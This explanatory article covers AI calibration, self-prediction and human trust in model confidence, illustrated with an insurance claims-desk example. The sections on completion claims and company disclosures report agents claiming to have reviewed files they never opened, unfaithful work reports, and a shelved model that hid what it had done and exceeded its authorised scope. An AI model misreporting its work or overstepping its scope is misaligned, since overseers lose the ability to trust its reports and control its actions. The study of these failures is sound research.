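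When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon led an updated version with 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The rise is large, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the test was updated.

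Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the model's rate of wrong answers as 4.2%, which could be a share of all the questions or only of those it didn't get right. If the figure is correct, a score of 54 implies that the model got roughly 56–58% of the questions right, got 2–4% wrong, and declined about 40%. When it answered, it was right about 93–97% of the time. An operator could work well with such a model if someone else handled the questions it declined.

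A low rate of wrong answers isn't enough, however. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. A model that small probably achieves this by declining nearly every question. The index can also hide differences between models. A model that gets 60% right and 40% wrong scores 20, and so does one that gets 30% right, gets 10% wrong and declines the rest. With the first, the claims handler would get an answer to every question but wouldn't know which 40% were wrong.

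Unanswerable questions are a harder test, because a model should decline them however much it knows. Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench, a benchmark of such questions, in 2025. According to a summary by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, they found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining and lead them to invent answers confidently. In a later study of their own, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's confidence figures were somewhat better when it used more reasoning effort. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how developers train a model and the second concerns how long a trained model works on a question.

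At the claims desk, a question about a burst pipe might be unanswerable because nobody has attached the policy. A model that is bad at declining would answer anyway, perhaps with 90% confidence, and the answer would look like any other.

A model may refuse a question for reasons unrelated to whether it can answer correctly. On ConfidenceBench, some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models often refused word-lookup questions, mostly to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. The Anthropic and Gemini 3 models almost never refused and lowered their stated confidence instead.

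### What moves the figure

Difficulty and subject make the biggest difference in these tests. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.15 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and works. The AUROC hardly changed (0.64 and 0.66). An operator who moved from SciQ to PopQA would find the confidence figures much too high, but about as useful as before for telling right answers from wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark of clinical questions by Testoni and Calixto as evidence that calibration varies significantly between domains, so a hospital shouldn't treat "medicine" as a single subject.

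Xia and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of instructions had little effect on stated confidence. They tried ten versions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and when the answer kept the same meaning, the stated confidence typically varied by only one or two percentage points. They didn't reword the questions, so their result doesn't show whether confidence would stay as stable if a claims handler described the same burst pipe in two ways. Changing the form of the request is riskier, because Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between confidence given as a number and confidence shown in other formats.

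This steadiness is partly a weakness. Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence changed when the meaning of the answer did. Compared with two answers that meant the same thing, two answers with different meanings differed in stated confidence by only about 3 percentage points more on SciQ and about 7 more on PopQA. The claims handler might ask the same question twice, hear first that the policy covers the pipe and then that it doesn't, and see roughly 90% both times. At most one of those answers can be right, and she could hardly tell which from the stated confidence.

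A simulation in the same study shows how such a model can still score well. Suppose the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0% to 100%, and a model's confidence reflects only how hard the question is, whatever answer it gives. Its ECE would be close to zero, its Brier score 0.17 and its AUROC 0.83, which are better than most of the real results above. Such confidence would help an operator decide which questions to check, but not which of two conflicting answers to believe.

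These tests mostly score a single reply, which makes the effect of user pushback harder to assess, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to longer conversations. If the claims handler asks "Are you sure?" and the model drops from 95% to 60%, she can't tell from a published score which figure is better. A convincing explanation shouldn't reassure her either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, one model gave a long and specific account of how it had gone wrong, yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six when it judged the answers blind. Asking "Are you sure?" about old claims with known outcomes would show whether the model backs down only when it is wrong or whenever someone objects.

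In a long answer, one confidence figure has to cover many claims. Suppose a letter makes ten factual statements, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole letter is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and with twenty statements it falls to about 36%. If the model puts 95% at the bottom of the letter, the operator can't tell whether the figure applies to each statement or to the letter as a whole.

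Voss reports a sanctions order of more than $110,000 against attorneys who submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. A single confidence figure for the whole filing would not have shown them which citations to check. ConfidenceBench and Humanity's Last Exam use multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so they don't measure this kind of failure.

### Using a published figure on different cases

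The claims log gives an idea of how much easier or harder cases would matter. In it, 96 of the 141 right answers carried a stated 95%, a share of 0.681. So did 24 of the 59 wrong ones, a share of 0.407. If those two shares stay the same while the overall accuracy, a, changes, then

Share right at 95% = 0.681a / (0.681a + 0.407(1 − a))

| Overall accuracy | Share right when the model states 95% |
|---|---|
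| 50% | 63% |
| 70.5% (the claims log) | 80% |
| 90% | 94% |

The stated 95% would be almost exactly right in an office with easy cases, but in one with hard cases, answers given at that confidence would be wrong more than a third of the time. The AUROC would be 0.65 in both. Someone who knows only a model's published ECE therefore needs to find out how hard the test was compared with their own work. Even then, the formula may give a misleading result, because new cases can also change how often the model gives high confidence to wrong answers, as happened with the authors' ages.

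Published figures may be more useful for choosing between models. Four models, or close versions, appear in both the ConfidenceBench and Humanity's Last Exam tables above. In order of ECE on ConfidenceBench, they are GPT-5 (0.067), Opus 4.6 (0.069), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.086) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.198). Their RMS calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam are 50%, 46%, 51% and 72%. The order is nearly the same, but the errors are much larger on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of the difference comes from the measures, since RMS error can't be lower than ECE on the same groups. But an RMS error of 0.46 implies an ECE of at least 0.46², or 0.21, which is three times Opus 4.6's ECE on ConfidenceBench.

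Four models are too few to establish a rule, and all four are old by the standards of late 2026. The claims desk could still reasonably use results like these to choose Gemini 3.1 Pro over Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the results don't show whether an answer about a burst pipe, given with 95% stated confidence, is safe to send to a customer. To decide that, the desk would first have to check a sample of the model's answers about the desk's own policies.

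## Whether models can report what they are able to do

Suppose the claims desk gives the model a longer job. It has to compare each of 20 old water-damage claims with its policy and list the ones the company wrongly refused. The model now works as an agent, opening files and running searches over many steps. The claims handler can ask it to forecast whether it will succeed before it starts, estimate its chances while it works, and report whether it succeeded when it stops. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on programming, where automatic tests can show whether the work succeeded.

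### Forecasts before the task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, although most did better than chance at judging which tasks they were more likely to solve. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at predicting their own success. Claude models were a partial exception, since their overconfidence fell steadily as their general ability rose. The researchers switched off written reasoning to prevent models from solving a task before predicting the result, so the figures may not hold for models that reason first.

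In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved the task and cost it $1 if it failed. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation.

The models' choices roughly fitted their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. Being more selective raises profits even when the choices are only slightly better than chance. A model that accepts half the contracts and solves 60% of those earns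 an average of 10 cents per contract offered. Telling a model about its past failures may therefore make it more cautious, but is unlikely to make it much better at picking which jobs to refuse.

The 100 software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) were harder, needing changes that averaged 107 lines across four files. Before each attempt, a separate copy of the model inspected the code, without changing or running anything, and estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it solved only 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27%.

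The AUROC was 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini, with wide margins of error. Claude would score 0.64, for example, if its forecasts sorted tasks into "likely" and "unlikely" groups, with 64% of the eventual successes and 36% of the failures in the "likely" group. About 40% of the "likely" tasks would then succeed, compared with 17% of the "unlikely" ones and 27% of all tasks. That could help an operator decide which tasks to try first, but most of the "likely" tasks would still fail.

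A second opinion from another company's model may not help. All three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks before work began, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Estimates during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also had a copy of the model read the agent's progress at three points and another copy review the finished code. These are the average estimates of success.

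| Model | Tasks solved | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | Review of finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The falling estimates brought average confidence closer to the true success rates, but confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes, and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Only Gemini became better at telling the two apart, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. If the claims handler stopped Claude whenever its confidence fell, she would stop tasks that were going to succeed about as often as tasks that were going to fail.

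Barkan and colleagues found the opposite. They asked ten OpenAI and Claude models for an estimate after every step on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The two studies used different tasks and also got their estimates differently. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to look for signs of confusion. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. An operator can't assume that a rising or falling estimate means the same thing in different products.

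The estimates rise again in the last column, where the reviewer saw the finished code but not the difficulties in writing it. Plausible code seems to reassure a reviewer. In one case, a copy of the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began, because it expected the exact name of a browser setting to be hard to find. Another copy reviewed the finished code, which in fact failed, and estimated 82% because the logic looked sound.

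Calibration improved when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT only became less confident overall, a correction that an operator with a log of past results could make more accurately by arithmetic. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, though the difference could be due to chance. The bug-hunting review cost 52 cents per task instead of 23, which is still cheap enough for an operator to ask "what is wrong with this?" routinely.

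### Claims of completion

When an agent finishes a task, it normally writes a report of what it did. An operator can check the report against the record of the agent's actions, so it is easier to show that a claim in the report is false than that a forecast was bad.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models jobs much like the one with the claims folder. Each model had to review a set of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and state how it had scoped the review. Each set was short enough for the model to handle all at once. The researchers counted a file as touched if the model had seen even one line found only in that file.

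Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its report. The table shows six of the models, with 100 runs each. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the maximum share of reports mentioning no gap that could have followed a complete review.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Did not admit a gap | Complete, if no gap admitted |
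|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 40 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 56 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 36 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 62 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 75 | 23% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 62 | 23% |
| All 12 models (1,140 runs) | 366 | 152 | 622 | 37% |

In 409 runs, the agent claimed to have read files it had never opened. In the other 213, it only left out that it had skipped files. That omission is easier to defend, because a reviewer may reasonably search for problems without opening every file, and silence about this arguably isn't a lie. Agents that made false claims missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. Requiring an agent to share the work among helper agents increased coverage, but most of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading.

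Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 of coding agents' reports on their work in real programming sessions. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support, though some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

They also studied cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent conceded. In one, the agent said its fix ensured that the database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. Resolving a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's recorded working time, which excludes the user's reading and thinking time.

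Agents' reports of failure seem much more trustworthy than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine were reports of completion. In one, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that all its citations resolved, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. An operator can therefore usually trust a report of failure, and should focus her checking on reports of success.

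Part of that checking can be automated. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agent's report, the record of its actions and a list of the kinds of false claim they had found. The model scored 93% on a measure that averages its performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. It scored about 13 points lower when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. Both checks need the record of the agent's actions, so the claims desk should choose a product that keeps one.

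### What the companies have disclosed

AI companies acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models and concedes that Opus 5 can pass on claims from helper agents without checking them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

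OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it at the end of September, partly because of how it reported its own actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, states that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

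The two failings may be connected to persistence, which users want. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. An agent that learns to persist may also learn to continue without permission, though OpenAI has yet to identify the cause. OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it with rewards for the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

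The news reports all rely on the Journal's account of OpenAI's own tests and give no rates, but they show that a newer model can be better at finishing work and worse at describing it.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

Asking a model about itself would make more sense if it had information about itself that nobody else could get. Researchers call this privileged access. They usually test for it by comparing the model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of an outside observer that has seen many examples of that behaviour.

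Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character of a reply would be. They then trained a different model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Training the other model on more examples didn't close the gap.

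In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with extra training that included no questions about the model. The model then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. This is hard to explain if it had only memorised facts about itself.

The advantage disappeared in the cases most useful to an operator, though. The models predicted features of long replies, such as their length, no better than always guessing the most common answer would. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its own answer, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. The claims handler would learn as much about how the model responds to pressure by asking a different model that had seen a record of its behavior.

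Critics have also offered a simpler explanation for the original advantage. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think the results show that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

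For an operator, the most relevant version of the test is whether a model can predict its own correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. How strong the predicting model was mattered more than whether it was judging its own answers. When the models had to predict from the question alone, there was again little sign of special self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a similar standard for introspection in general, which a model meets only if it can report on its own state better than another model given the same information.

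In his own experiments, Lindsey steered a Claude model's internal state towards a concept and asked whether the model detected an injected "thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injection that hadn't happened, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the internal probabilities of open models showed signs of the injection, although the models denied it by default in their written replies.

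In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers added "manipulated text" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell it from an injected thought.

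Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient, which is weaker than saying that models can't introspect. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise calls the results on privileged access mixed. The dispute matters less to the claims desk than to philosophers, because even if Lindsey's interpretation is right, detecting one in five planted concepts is very different from knowing whether a two-hour job will succeed. A record of similar jobs is a better source for that than the model.

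### How often the model stops to ask

An agent can also reveal doubt by stopping. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

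Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

Claude's reasons for stopping weaken the finding as evidence of self-knowledge. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. It also stopped to gather test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%), or get approval (11%). None of these common reasons was doubt about whether it could do the job. An agent that asks sensible questions about the claims folder may still be unable to process it, and the operator shouldn't take its silence about its ability as a sign that it can.

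As users gained experience, they more often let Claude act without their approving each step, from about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted more often, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. New users have less need to interrupt because they approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

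Anthropic regards this as active monitoring, which is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Seventeen per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 32% because the user wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections. The experienced group may differ from the beginners in other ways, since people who found the agent unreliable could have given up before reaching 750 sessions. The data come from one company's product, used mostly for software, and Claude did the classifying.

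### Measured horizons and assigning a task

METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents' abilities by testing them instead of relying on the agents' own reports. It gives agents tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks or estimates how long they would take, and measures how the agents' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

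This doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, or that an operator can safely hand it a five-hour job. It would fail half of them. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is far shorter. A simple example shows why. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, and that the 50% horizon is exactly five hours. (METR's measured curves need not have this slope.)

| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
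|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2.5 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 75 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 minutes | 19 to 1 | 95% |

The folder of 20 claims would take the claims handler five hours, at fifteen minutes a claim. If her work followed this curve, the model would have a 50% chance of processing the whole folder correctly, an 80% chance for five claims, and about a 95% chance for a single claim.

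Splitting the folder helps only if she checks each batch. If she gives the model four batches of five and checks none, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or 41% if the errors are independent, which is no better than handing over the whole folder. Suppose that checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work and always finds a failure, and that she redoes any failed job by hand. With the whole folder, she would spend an hour checking and an average of two and a half hours redoing. With four batches, she would spend an hour checking and an average of one hour redoing.

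A horizon is still an average over METR's tasks, and old insurance claims may be much easier or harder for a model than software tasks of the same length. Anthropic also notes that METR measures agents in an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real consequences. The claims desk could draw its own rough curve by giving the model batches of one, five and 20 old claims with known outcomes and counting how many batches it gets entirely right. A batch should not count as a success just because the agent reports finishing it.

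## How people read a model's confidence

The claims desk can use its log to correct a stated 95% to 80%. The correction helps only if the claims handler notices the figure, understands it, weighs it against her own opinion and acts differently. People without special training can go wrong at each of these steps.

### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Most answers come without a confidence figure, so people judge them by their wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimates of a model's accuracy with the model's internal confidence. The 301 participants, American residents without special expertise, each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the internal confidence, which the researchers took from token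 probabilities for exam questions and from the true-or-false check for trivia.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, described below, with 179 other people.

| Model and measure | Internal confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
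| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between people and model the "calibration gap" and the difference in AUROC the "discrimination gap". Their calibration gap differs from the signed average defined earlier. Both gaps were 0.16 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was only 0.02, but the discrimination gap was 0.19, the largest of the three. People's overall trust in that model was nearly as accurate as its internal confidence, yet they were only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

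The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence evenly, which made the trivia set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of these questions correctly, compared with 85% in a larger sample. Someone who had learned from ordinary use to expect 85% would have seemed to overestimate the model. But PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and people misjudged its accuracy the most.

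In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. The shortest replies gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words, while the long GPT-3.5 explanations had a median of 115 words. People's estimates rose with the stated certainty, as they should, but also with length. The extra text didn't help them find the errors (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies). The claims handler would probably trust four paragraphs from the model about the burst pipe more than one line, even though the extra length wouldn't justify more trust.

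To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the trials in which it already did. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. Both measures improved for all three models. This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same data they used to score the result, which makes the method look better than it is. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUROC was 0.649, both still better than with the default explanations.

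### Whether people notice the signal

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that models rarely state their confidence unless asked. People also tend to rely on a plain "The answer is..." even more than on an answer that begins with a strong expression of certainty. They seem to take the lack of a warning as a good sign, but it may only mean that nobody asked for one.

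People may also make little use of a displayed confidence figure. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own guess, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence figure and a short explanation, and gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions, and one of them noted from video what the teams cited when they revised a guess. Teams cited agreement with or between the AIs in 54.8% of revisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and confidence figures in 2.2%.

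Gor and colleagues conclude that confidence did not strongly predict switching to an AI's answer. Their study didn't vary the confidence figures experimentally, so it can't isolate their effect, and a player could have been swayed by a figure without mentioning it. The teams were right to be wary, because revisions that followed the figures were correct only 52.3% of the time. On a question about which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. If the claims desk used two models, it would need a separate log for each before it could compare their figures.

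This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that wording had a strong effect. The most likely explanation is that their participants had little besides the wording to judge by, whereas the trivia players also had their own knowledge, their teammates and a second AI.

The players did better when they judged an AI by its record. On another kind of question, an AI teammate could answer without human approval unless the team had muted it, so the team had to decide whether to mute it before seeing any answer or confidence figure. Across 387 of these decisions, an AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, capturing 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them. But only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment, and most came too late, after the AI had already lost the team points.

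### Turning words into probabilities

The participants in the wording experiment ranked "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" in the right order, but such phrases have no fixed probability. Rathi and colleagues tested how much the effect of such phrases depends on language. They recruited 135 bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 for each pair of languages. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

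People relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. In Japanese they also relied more on hedged answers than the same people did in English. This may be sensible, because Japanese speakers routinely hedge more. GPT-4o also hedges more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak, compared with about 4% in English. A warning that works for English-speaking staff may therefore have little effect on Japanese-speaking staff.

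The researchers also multiplied each reliance rate by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded exam answers that were wrong, which gave an "overreliance risk" of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. This risk was calculated rather than observed, because participants never saw a complete answer and the reliance and error rates came from different questions. The calculation also assumes that people would rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones.

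### Explanations and displays

An explanation can change how far people trust an answer even if the stated confidence stays the same. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. An AI had answered half of them correctly. The participants were split into five groups of 25, each shown a different kind of explanation, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

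| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust by making people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, and the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points without raising acceptance of wrong ones. The main text reports no significance tests. Each group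 judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

False trust was lowest when people saw arguments for and against the answer, which is another reason to ask a model what is wrong with its answer. Relying on how helpful an explanation feels would be riskier for the claims handler. When people rated the model's full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

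Displays of uncertainty can also have the wrong effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, half of which an AI had answered wrongly. One group of 48 saw no display of uncertainty. Each of the others saw either a single bar for the whole answer, a separate figure for each step of the argument, or red shading on the individual words the model was less sure of. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

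The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was similar whether the AI was right (82.7% to 88.6%) or wrong (51.7% to 57.3%). People's accuracy was about 65% with or without the shading. This may be because most words in a fluent answer have a high probability, and a page with little red on it looks safe even if the one fact that matters is wrong.

The step-by-step figures didn't increase agreement, but people who saw them searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for the group that saw no uncertainty information. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues also report fewer clicks on links, though their numbers are inconsistent. The level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences, because the shading used token probabilities while the other displays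 used figures that the model stated.

### Weighing the model against one's own opinion

Suppose a claims handler's first guess about whether a policy covers a claim is right 70% of the time, and the model's answer is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%. If "covered" and "not covered" are equally common and her errors are independent of the model's, she can combine her guess with the model's answer by multiplying the odds.

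| Her first guess | Odds that the model is right | Chance that the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's answer | 4 × 7/3 = 28 to 3 | 90% |
| Opposite to the model's answer | 4 × 3/7 = 12 to 7 | 63% |

She therefore has good reason to open the policy when she and the model disagree. Agreement is reassuring, but less so if the same unusual clause can mislead them both.

To use this rule, she has to form an opinion before she sees the model's answer, as the trivia teams did. Even then, the teams gave too much weight to agreement. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer across all questions, but 64.5% when one AI repeated their wrong guess.

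When teams had no guess or weren't confident in the one they had, they took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. That is reasonable in a game where they had nothing better to offer and couldn't look anything up. At the claims desk, where people can read the policy, doing the same would mean sending out a wrong answer about one time in four.

In the medical study, uncertainty displays lowered people's confidence in their own final answers but did not significantly change their confidence in the AI's answers. On a five-point scale, their confidence in their own answers was 4.25 without a display, 4.09 with the single bar and 3.96 with the step-by-step figures. They may have taken the display as a sign that the question was difficult for anyone to answer.

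### Better-calibrated trust and the same decisions

In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, showing people an AI's confidence scores made their trust better calibrated but did not make their decisions more accurate. According to Palod and colleagues, accuracy didn't improve because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at the same level of confidence.

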